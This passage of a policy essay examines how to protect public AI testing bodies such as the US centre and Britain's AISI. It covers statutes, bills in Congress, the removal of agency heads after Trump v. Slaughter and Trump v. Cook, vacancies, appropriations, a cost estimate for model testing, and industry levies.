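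In late May 2025 Pete Hegseth, then Secretary of Defense, cut the office from 94 employees and 46 contractors to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In his memorandum he described the functions he was removing as redundant or not required by statute, and the Pentagon estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. CNN, citing unnamed officials, reported that the cut followed the office's decision to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. The timing does not prove the motive, since every large organisation has some duplication and Hegseth was also making cuts elsewhere.

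The statute protected the post of director, the direct line to the Secretary, the annual report and the rule on full production, and Hegseth could not have removed any of these without Congress. It did not protect the number of staff. It requires "sufficient professional staff" for the director's duties, but in practice the Secretary judges what is sufficient. The office, which was responsible for more than 200 weapons programmes, therefore kept all its formal powers but lost half its employees. The protections that survived were specific duties and conditions on other people's decisions, and an AI testing body would be safer with more of these. For example, a law could forbid a government department to buy an AI model until the legislature had received the testers' report on it.

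Dual reporting is weaker in Britain, where civil servants who appear before parliamentary committees do so on behalf of ministers. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. On 13 October it gave evidence to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose formal remit is the business department, so the MPs who questioned it were not those who normally scrutinise its parent department.

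### What a statute adds

AISI has no statutory basis. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, notes that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. The US centre is in the same position. Ministers can create a body without a statute in weeks and change its remit as the technology changes, which was useful in 2023, when it was unclear what testing advanced AI would involve.

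A statute takes longer than an administrative decision, but only a statute can ensure that only the legislature can abolish the body, or give the body rights against outsiders, such as access to a company's models. It also gives committees and courts a written legal duty against which to check what officials do. When the Commerce Department stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments, critics could cite the president's AI plan against the decision, but there was no law they could cite.

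Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the main House bills, argues that a statute would give the centre continuity. The centre has had similar functions under two administrations, and he told the January 2026 hearing at which Kratsios spoke that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a fresh agency. Kratsios agreed that the centre should have a statute, but wanted it to concentrate on standards. The two could support the same bill while hoping for rather different bodies, and a narrow remit fixed in law would be hard to widen later. A statute also does not in itself provide money or staff, as OTA and the Pentagon test office show.

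### The bills in Congress

On 26 February 2026, senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would put the centre into law. A Senate committee passed an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but it did not become law.

In the House, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June. As Transformer describes it, one section would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees.

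The most important bill for the centre is the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), whose June text would make some improvements. It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within NIST and appoint a director. In response to the events of June 2026, it would also require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office.

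Other provisions would leave the centre much as it is. Agreements with companies would remain voluntary, the director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and the text rules out any regulatory or enforcement power. The section would expire after five years. Transformer reports that the bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, but under the June text the Secretary "may" conduct one, and it would consider only locations within the Commerce Department. The Secretary, not the director, would submit the yearly report to Congress. The director would therefore have a direct line to the White House but not to Congress, whereas dual reporting requires both.

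A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits by private organisations. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Trahan and others. The following details come from Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter critical of the plan. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own plans. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan itself is good enough. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would license these organisations, and GAO would check the market for them every year.

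The public body in this design supervises testers and does little testing itself. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a law can, and that government can revoke the licence of one whose work is poor. The newsletter warns instead of a bottleneck, in which a few approved firms could decide how fast everybody else may move. Officials would also need enough testers of their own to recognise poor work before they could revoke a licence for it.

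Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to do the reviews because he thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers could generally deploy a model only if they followed its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. An intelligence agency can handle classified threats that NIST cannot, but it publishes little. The NSA also uses software flaws for its own spying, so it has a reason to keep some findings secret.

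None of these bills had become law by early December. Saxena reported on 17 September that the bills from the split draft had cleared the House Science Committee but had not reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 24 November the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

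Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), they have not settled which committee will handle AI, and some future chairs are lobbying against a special panel. There are also proposals for a new federal agency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until such an agency exists, and a plan by Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed for an independent safety agency.

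### Should the tester also enforce?

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises AISI but lists ten gaps around it. These include the lack of any legal power to see models, verify companies' safety claims or halt a deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about the model's safety.

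The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, rather than AISI, to hold the missing powers. The regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, and delay, prohibit or suspend a system. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The recommendations do not bind the government. In October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

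Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had instead recommended a single statutory body that could both test AI systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. The three lawyers doubt that one regulator could know enough about every sector, but their objection is to the regulator's breadth and would apply equally if it did no testing.

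The usual argument for separating testing from enforcement is that engineers will show more to a tester who cannot fine their employer. American law applies this idea to accidents by keeping the NTSB's reports out of civil damages cases, and the proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would do something similar for AI. It would create a board within CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to investigate major cyber incidents, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The argument is strong while access is voluntary, because a company that feels threatened can stop cooperating. It weakens once the law requires access, as the Commons committee also wants. Companies could still hold some things back, since an inspector cannot demand a document without suspecting that it exists.

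A better argument for separating evaluators from enforcers is that an enforcer has past decisions to defend. A regulator that cleared a model in March is a poor judge in June of whether the model was safe. The same concern was much of the reason for separating the NTSB from the department that regulates transport. The Commons committee's point about accountability is also sound, because testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but deciding how much help is too much is a political question.

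The main argument against separating testing from enforcement is that findings fail to reach the enforcer. In June 2026 the US centre and the export-control office that restricted Anthropic's models were parts of the same department, yet the centre's tests seem to have had little influence. A regulator in a different department would be further removed from the testers. Separation also needs two sets of scarce experts, because a regulator that cannot follow a technical report has to trust either the testers or the company. The EU avoided both problems by giving the AI Office the power to test and the Commission, which the office is part of, the power to fine.

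On balance, the evaluator should be separate from the regulator, but the reasons for separating them apply to decisions and not to information. AISI's director should not also decide whether a model goes on sale, but the regulator should have a legal right to AISI's full results and technical staff who can understand them. The American AI Security and Innovation Act would do nearly the reverse. Its June text would bar any government from regulating a company's related activity using information the company had given the centre. Read broadly, this could stop a regulator from acting on a danger that the centre found through access the company had provided.

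In November 2026 Australia's government proposed a new AI safety regulator to enforce mandatory requirements. A parliamentary committee then recommended more money for the country's existing AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must hand over, though regulators could still investigate the same matter themselves and penalise what they found.

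## Protecting the head of the body from dismissal

Someone who can dismiss the head of a testing body can influence its reports without editing them. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, and said without evidence that officials had rigged them. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the statute allowed the President to end it early. The Commerce Department faced even fewer legal limits when it dropped Collin Burns from the US centre, because no law governed the post.

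Legislatures can make dismissals slower, harder or less useful to the person ordering them. In the United States, however, two Supreme Court decisions of 29 June 2026 limit Congress's power to do this, though the limits are probably loosest for the least powerful bodies.

### Terms, causes, notice and appointments

If the head's fixed term is longer than an electoral cycle, most governments inherit a head whom a previous government chose. A head who cannot serve a second term also has no reason to seek reappointment. But a fixed term only limits how long the head can serve, and does not by itself prevent dismissal. Congress set a ten-year term for FBI directors partly to keep them out of presidential politics, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

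For-cause protection, which the legislature has to write into law, forbids dismissal except for stated reasons, often "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes and reports on them, but cannot stop them. Its report on the bulk collection of telephone records was instrumental in Congress's decision to end that programme, according to a court brief by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. In January 2025 the White House told members of the board to resign or be dismissed, and two of them sued.

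The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reports that in May 2025 a district judge held that the board's design implied protection for its members and ordered the government to reinstate them. In July an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that order, noting that the statute contained no language restricting the President's power to dismiss members and that the Supreme Court had inferred such a restriction only for bodies that decide legal cases. A sentence in the statute protecting members from dismissal would have removed that argument. By January 2026 the appeals court had put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court.

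A notice rule lets the government dismiss the head for any reason but makes it tell the legislature first. In the United States, inspectors general audit federal agencies from within. Since 2022 the law has required the President to give both chambers of Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons specific to the case, before removing one. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing changing priorities and giving no notice. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask for the missing reasons. Eight of those dismissed sued.

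In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the eight, largely because the President could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. The government therefore loses little by breaking a notice rule if it needs no good reason for the dismissal. Congress could also have required a cause. Before the 2026 decisions, the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* judged that this would probably be constitutional for most inspectors general, but warned that the law was changing.

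Protecting the head from dismissal also protects any bias they were appointed with. William Humphrey, the official at the centre of the leading American case, was a former congressman whose main qualification, according to Justice Neil Gorsuch's account, seems to have been loyalty to the party in power. Requiring support from more than one side for an appointment reduces this risk. The director of the Office of Technology Assessment served a six-year term and answered to a board with equal numbers from each party. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, has a simpler arrangement in which the Chancellor chooses the chair but needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss them. That would suit AISI, since a minister would still make the choice and the statute could be short.

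### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1933 without claiming any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), saying that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members did not have to answer to the President. Congress relied on that ruling to create dozens of independent agencies.

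In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one person, the President, who cannot carry out the laws alone, is responsible for the people who help, and so must be able to remove them. Chief Justice John Roberts found the same view in the First Congress's debates of 1789 and in a 1926 case about a postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and the Court had already classed each of these powers as executive.

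Roberts also argued that officials whom the President cannot remove tend to fall under the influence of Congress instead of escaping politics, and that voters lose track of whom to blame. This concern about accountability is a strong objection to protecting people who fine companies. It is weaker against protecting testers, because somebody else decides what to do about their results, and voters can hold that person responsible.

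Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had created protected agencies for more than a century. She also complained that the majority had not defined its exceptions.

*Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, had the opposite outcome. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that judges may review whether a President has sufficient cause, that a governor must receive notice and a chance to respond, and that a court may keep her in office while she sues. It did not decide whether the allegation was true or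 serious enough to justify dismissal.

Roberts justified the exception by treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which influenced the money supply without full presidential control. The Congressional Research Service calls this the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for similar predecessors when other officials sue. A body that tests AI models has no obvious predecessor from the 1790s, so its defenders would need another argument.

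### The trade-off between power and protection

Under what *Slaughter* leaves of the old precedent, an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not come under the removal rule. Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not impose them on the President. In a later part of the opinion, which five justices joined, Roberts cited an earlier case that treated "investigative and informative" powers as an aid to lawmaking. A body that only runs tests and reports the results could fit that description, but one that issues licenses or fines could not.

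In December 2025, while *Slaughter* was pending, the D.C. Circuit had already suggested that the old precedent might survive only for purely advisory bodies. It took "quasi-legislative" work to mean investigating, writing reports and making recommendations to Congress. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had protected the members of the privacy board partly because the board held no executive power beyond what the FTC had in 1935. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) describes the new rule as covering the heads of agencies that make rules, enforce them or decide cases, a list that does not include testing.

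Considerable evidence also counts against this reading. The *Slaughter* opinion approvingly quotes a scholar's view that treating investigative powers as anything but executive requires "blind feats of definition". An analysis in the National Law Review lists "substantial investigative" functions among the FTC's executive powers. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was exceptionally broad. And when the D.C. Circuit suspended the privacy board ruling, the board's limited role of reviewing and reporting did not protect its members from removal.

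Courts have not settled which bodies exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the majority gave no comprehensive definition of the term, and DLA Piper expects lower courts to decide agency by agency. The argument that an evaluation body does not exercise executive power seems plausible if it works for Congress, but weak if it sits inside a department and its tests mainly help the President's own officials. For the US centre, moving the reporting line to Congress would probably do more to protect its head than adding "for cause" to a bill.

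A 1985 law on the budget deficit required GAO's head, the comptroller general, to calculate spending cuts that the President then had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck this down because Congress, not the President, can remove the comptroller general, who therefore may not hold executive powers. For a testing body, this means that writing a report which officials must carry out counts as executing the law, even if the author only did calculations. A rule that bars a department from buying a model until the legislature has received the testers' report looks safer, because the purchase depends on the report arriving, not on the model passing.

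The hardest case is a testing body with a legal right to demand access to a company's model, a power it badly needs. Under *Slaughter*, an agency carrying out a mandate "against private parties" exercises executive power. But congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and the D.C. Circuit described the power to investigate and report as one Congress could give its own committees. A cautious statute might let the body request access and leave the Justice Department to enforce the request in court. The head's protection would then be easier to defend, but an administration that disliked the tests could decline to enforce the request.

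In Britain, Parliament could give AISI's director both a protected term and compulsory access, because no court there can strike down an Act of Parliament.

### Heads inside a department

*Slaughter* concerned officials at the top of their agencies, so it does not settle whether the director of the US centre, who works for the Commerce Secretary, can be protected from dismissal. American law calls such subordinates inferior officers if they hold significant authority, and the Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict their removal. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, says that the decision does not resolve the status of inferior officers and civil servants but could be used to argue that the President can remove them too.

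The National Law Review piece predicts that the legal answer will matter less than it seems, because a President can order the head of the agency to dismiss the protected subordinate, and most heads would rather comply than lose their own jobs.

A similar dispute arose at the Library of Congress, where Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, advises Congress on copyright. In May 2025 Trump removed her superior, the Librarian of Congress. The next day her office released a report questioning some of the ways AI companies train on copyrighted work, and the day after that the administration dismissed her. Two days later Trump named Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official, as acting Librarian. Appeals judges let Perlmutter stay in her job while she sued because they doubted that Blanche could lawfully fill the vacancy above her, and the Supreme Court left that order in place without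 ruling on the merits.

Ordinary staff depend on civil service rules, which have also weakened. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The D.C. Circuit held in December 2025 that the President may remove the board's members without cause, and the day after *Slaughter* the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to DLA Piper.

### The heads of GAO and the National Audit Office

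Both countries protect their chief government auditors far better than their AI testers. The comptroller general is limited to one 15-year term. A commission of congressional leaders from both parties proposes candidates, the President nominates one, and the Senate votes. Congress can remove the comptroller general by impeachment or, after a hearing, by a joint resolution that states a cause. The President can veto the resolution. Congress has never used either method. Since GAO works for Congress and issues reports, its head fits *Slaughter*'s remaining exception better than almost any other official.

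The comptroller and auditor general, who leads Britain's National Audit Office, serves a single ten-year term. The Prime Minister proposes the appointment to the House of Commons with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention comes from the opposition. Removing the comptroller requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, and a government that controls the Commons normally lacks a majority in the Lords.

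In 2011, Parliament limited the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General to a single ten-year term. Sir John Bourn had held the post for 20 years, and the press had criticised his travel spending. Strong protection from dismissal also protects a poor head, so the term should be limited but long enough to outlast a government.

| | Comptroller general (GAO) | Comptroller and auditor general (UK) | Director of the US centre |
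|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 15 years, once | 10 years, once | None |
| Who chooses | President and Senate, after a cross-party commission proposes names | Commons, on a motion by the Prime Minister with the committee chair's agreement | Commerce Secretary |
| Who can remove | Congress, for cause or by impeachment | Both Houses of Parliament | Commerce Secretary |
| Who fills a vacancy | The deputy or, if there is none, an employee the outgoing head named | Parliament can appoint a temporary holder | Whomever the Commerce Secretary picks |

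GAO's succession rules matter because it often has no confirmed head. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown presented GAO's budget request to Congress as acting comptroller general in March 2026 (*Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Dodaro had been acting head for almost three years before his confirmation in 2010, and James Hinchman, who led GAO before Dodaro's predecessor, had been acting head for two. GAO kept publishing critical reports throughout. The law that lets Presidents choose acting officials in the executive branch expressly excludes GAO, so its acting head has always come from inside the agency.

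In Britain, by contrast, Bourn's deputy, Tim Burr, took the full title when Bourn retired in 2008 and held it until a permanent successor arrived the following year. He therefore had the same legal protection as any other holder.

### How a vacancy does the work of a dismissal

A government that wants to keep a body quiet can leave its top post empty or appoint a temporary head. This requires no cause, notice or vote. It also avoids a lawsuit, since Slaughter, Cook and Perlmutter could each sue to keep their jobs, but nobody loses a job when a post stays vacant. The US centre's director resigned in July 2026, and the head of its parent agency took on the work as a second job. Even if the bill before the House had already been law and had included for-cause protection, it would not have helped, because there was no director to protect.

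Boards are also vulnerable because many cannot act without a quorum, a minimum number of members. The dismissals of January 2025 left the privacy board with one member when it needed three, and the two dismissed members who sued alleged that the sole purpose was to deprive it of a quorum. A board can also lack a quorum without any dismissals. The Merit Systems Protection Board had none from January 2017 until March 2022 because the Senate had not confirmed enough members, and it built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

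The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the ways Congress could still restrain agencies after *Slaughter*, but concedes that they may stop an agency from acting at all. That risk might be acceptable for a regulator, since inaction leaves companies alone, but such rules are a mistake for an evaluation or audit body because its opponents usually want it to stay silent. The body's statute should let staff keep testing and publishing no matter how many seats are empty.

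A body with a single head needs a named deputy, ideally a career official, who takes over automatically with full power to publish. In 2022 Congress took a similar step, limiting the choice of acting inspectors general largely to people already working in inspector general offices. The statute could also bar the acting head from holding another post and, after perhaps six months, let a legislative committee choose a successor from a list drawn up by a panel. In the United States that last step would be safe only for a body that belongs to Congress, since the Constitution does not let Congress appoint executive officials. The other rules do not limit the President's power to remove people, so they do not obviously conflict with *Slaughter*. They make a dismissal less rewarding, because the replacement is a colleague who has read the same test results.

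## Securing the money

Even a director who is hard to dismiss needs money for testers and computers, and every way of funding a public body lets somebody reduce the amount. Legislators who vote on the money every year can cut it every year, and officials can be slow to release it. If the money comes from a levy on industry, somebody still approves the amount. The funding source therefore determines which opponents can restrict a body's money and whether they have to do it in public.

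### Yearly appropriations: the US centre

Congress's 2026 spending law set a minimum for NIST's AI work but only a maximum for the US centre within it, so NIST could have given the centre nothing and still complied. These limits protect NIST's AI research from cuts and keep the centre from taking too much of the money for the rest of that research.

The maximum also limits officials who want to give the centre more money. If a run of new models had left the centre needing $15 million, NIST would have had to ask the appropriations committees, because the same law restricts agencies from moving money between programmes. According to Federal Budget IQ, the law also bars agencies from reducing any listed programme without the committees' approval, but it is unclear what counts as a reduction when a programme has only a maximum. Legislators who want to protect a small office should write a separate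 minimum for it into the act itself.

Even a minimum does not ensure that an agency spends the money on time. In fiscal 2025 Congress provided $51.0 million for NIST's AI work, and NIST committed $38.2 million that year, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027*. The programme had 81 posts but only 67 full-time staff. The government-wide hiring freeze for most of 2025 probably explains part of the gap.

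A president can also withhold money deliberately. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the President ask Congress to cancel funds and withhold them for up to 45 days while it decides. In late August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the fiscal year that much of it would expire before the 45 days were up. GAO, whose own budget a House bill would have halved that year, considers this tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let Trump go on withholding about $4 billion. The tactic works only on money that expires, so a new body should ask for money it can carry over, as NIST did with $81.0 million of its research appropriation from 2025 to 2026.

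The President's 2027 budget requests $27 million for the centre, according to NIST's full budget document. Gates and Szakal give $28 million, apparently because they include an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work. Of the $16 million increase, about $11 million would pay for rapid tests of new models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST planned to create 34 posts, mostly for scientists and engineers at salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. In the first year, about a third of the increase would go to staff, and most of the rest to research contracts, services and equipment.

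The request also contains a target that Congress can check. NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports on advanced models in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029 with the increase, compared with four in 2027 and five by 2029 without it. Officials halted most of the centre's publications in June 2026, about two months after NIST gave Congress these numbers. A committee would not need to see classified results to ask how the centre will meet the target.

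Until Congress acts on the request, the stopgap law holds agencies at 2026 levels, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The House's draft bill would cut NIST as a whole by 29.6%, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The bill would also give $450 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office that restricted Anthropic's models in June. That is $215 million more than in 2026, an increase 13 times the one requested for the centre. The comparison is rough because export controls cover much more than AI models, but it suggests that Congress can find money for technology security when an office has enforcement powers.

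H.R. 9363, the House bill to put the centre into law, would authorise less than the President requested. Before approving it, the House Science Committee added a duty to develop standards for AI agents. An earlier draft by the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), listed 27 duties for the centre, including licensing private auditors, listing occupations that need training, and studying how AI could help the government catch fraud. When a centre has many duties and a small budget, its director can be blamed for neglecting any of them, and a minister can easily steer the staff towards the harmless ones.

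| Yearly amount for the US centre | What the figure is | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Maximum for fiscal 2026 | Enacted | Federal Budget IQ |
| $11 million | NIST's own figure for the existing budget | In use as the base for 2027 | NIST |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Not enacted | NIST |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee only | House Science Committee |
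| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn | House Science Committee |

### A multi-year settlement: AISI

Mint calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models, citing £240 million from the British government in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. The £66 million was for 2025-26 only, and the £240 million covers the following four years.

Such a settlement is weak because it fixes the sum before anyone knows how much work there will be. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025-26, which is 16% less than AISI had that year.

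If ministers spread the £120 million they added in October 2026 evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100 million a year. The Straits Times reports that the money followed months of growing concern, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. A body that gets more money only after incidents will always recruit staff later than it needs them, even though it is reasonable for a government to spend more as evidence of danger grows.

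The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab and AISI may compete for the same few specialists, so a larger budget for the whole field could make recruitment harder for AISI.

The budget of Britain's National Audit Office is better protected. A commission of MPs examines it and presents it to the House of Commons, so the Treasury, whose spending the office audits, does not set it. AISI could have a similar arrangement if Parliament passed a law establishing it.

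### What a testing body costs

The rough calculation below helps explain why proposals for the US centre range from $20 million to $100 million. The pay figures draw on NIST's request, and the other assumptions are illustrative.

Suppose a body tests 12 new models a year for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. That makes 36 rounds of testing a year. If each round takes five people about nine weeks, or roughly one person-year, the body needs 36 testers. Another 24 people build new tests, because the old ones become too easy for newer models, and 20 handle management, security, legal agreements and publication, for a total of 80 staff. With average pay of $160,000 and benefits at 37% of pay, which is NIST's ratio, each employee costs $219,200 a year.

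Each round also uses computing, which costs $200,000 if testers set a model 100 tasks and run each one 20 times at $100 a run. They repeat the tasks because a model can fail once and succeed the next time. Outside specialists, such as biologists, cost $250,000 for each model, and premises, equipment and travel add a quarter to the cost of staff.

| | 12 models, $100 a run | 12 models, $500 a run | 24 models, $500 a run |
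|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $17.5 million | $17.5 million | $25.4 million |
| Computing | $7.2 million | $36.0 million | $72.0 million |
| Outside specialists | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Premises, equipment and travel | $4.4 million | $4.4 million | $6.4 million |
| Total | $32.1 million | $60.9 million | $109.8 million |

Even the cheapest version costs more than the President requested and three times the centre's budget. On $10 million a year, the body could not afford even the 44 people who build the tests and run the office, who would cost about $12 million with their premises and equipment.

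The largest uncertainty is the cost of running each test. A short question costs almost nothing, while an AI agent that works for hours on a simulated corporate network can cost a great deal. A budget based on staff numbers will therefore fall short as the tasks get longer, even if the number of models stays the same. A separate budget line for computing, reviewed every year, would be sensible.

Paying a few experts more costs much less. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 of them as much as the Vice President's official salary, roughly $290,000. In this example that would add less than $3 million a year. The higher salaries would narrow the gap with AI companies, but not close it, for people willing to serve for a few years. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the centre needed to recruit talented people for such "tours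 of duty".

### Levies on industry

A levy is a compulsory charge on industry that pays for oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, has depended on one since Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Each year the board draws up a budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approves it. The board then divides most of the cost among listed companies in proportion to their market value. The audit firms it inspects pay only small fees, so most of the money comes from companies whose shareholders benefit from honest audits.

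Because a levy funds the PCAOB, Congress does not vote on its budget each year, but the SEC still approves the budget and appoints the members. In July 2025 a new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. The board's budget then fell from about $400 million in 2025 to about $362 million in 2026. In 2025 the House also passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill. The most serious threats to the board came from the government, though companies and audit firms had long complained about the cost of its rules.

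Many American fees give an agency no independence from Congress. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $5.16 billion for the Patent and Trademark Office, all of it covered by applicants' fees, but Congress still decides how much the office may spend. In the past, it has limited the office to spending less than it collected. The power to charge fees can also expire. The Environmental Protection Agency's authority to collect them under the main law on toxic chemicals now runs only until 11 December 2026, because Congress postponed a longer renewal as the midterm elections approached, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

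New York State may be the first government to impose a levy of this kind on AI developers. Its RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, created an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already charges its running costs to the banks and insurers it supervises, and the amended act lets it charge large AI developers for the new office in the same way. The act is due to take effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how developers will respond.

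#### What a small levy would raise

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $100 million a year, about ten times the US centre's budget and enough for all but the most expensive version of the testing body above.

The calculation assumes that both companies pay on their worldwide revenue, that no other company pays, and that July's revenue continues for a whole year. Annualised revenue scales a recent month's or quarter's sales up to a year, so a levy on the previous year's actual sales would raise much less while the companies are growing fast. The levy would also raise less in a slump. If revenue halved, a fixed rate of 0.1% would raise only $50 million, although the models would be no less dangerous.

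The PCAOB avoids this problem by setting its budget first and then dividing the cost among companies. A body that needed $60.9 million would charge 0.061% on revenue of $100 billion, and the rate would double to 0.122% if revenue halved. Companies would complain about paying a larger share of their revenue in a bad year, but the testing would continue.

Governments also have to choose what to base fees on. The European Union charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to a maximum of 0.05% of worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss can therefore pay nothing, which would be a serious flaw for AI, where developers spend heavily before they make a profit. Meta and TikTok challenged the EU's fees, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees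 in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. Other governments could avoid this problem by putting the formula in the statute.

A charge for each test would be simpler to calculate, but it would give companies a reason to submit fewer models and the body a reason to please the companies paying it.

#### Does a levy make a body beholden to the firms?

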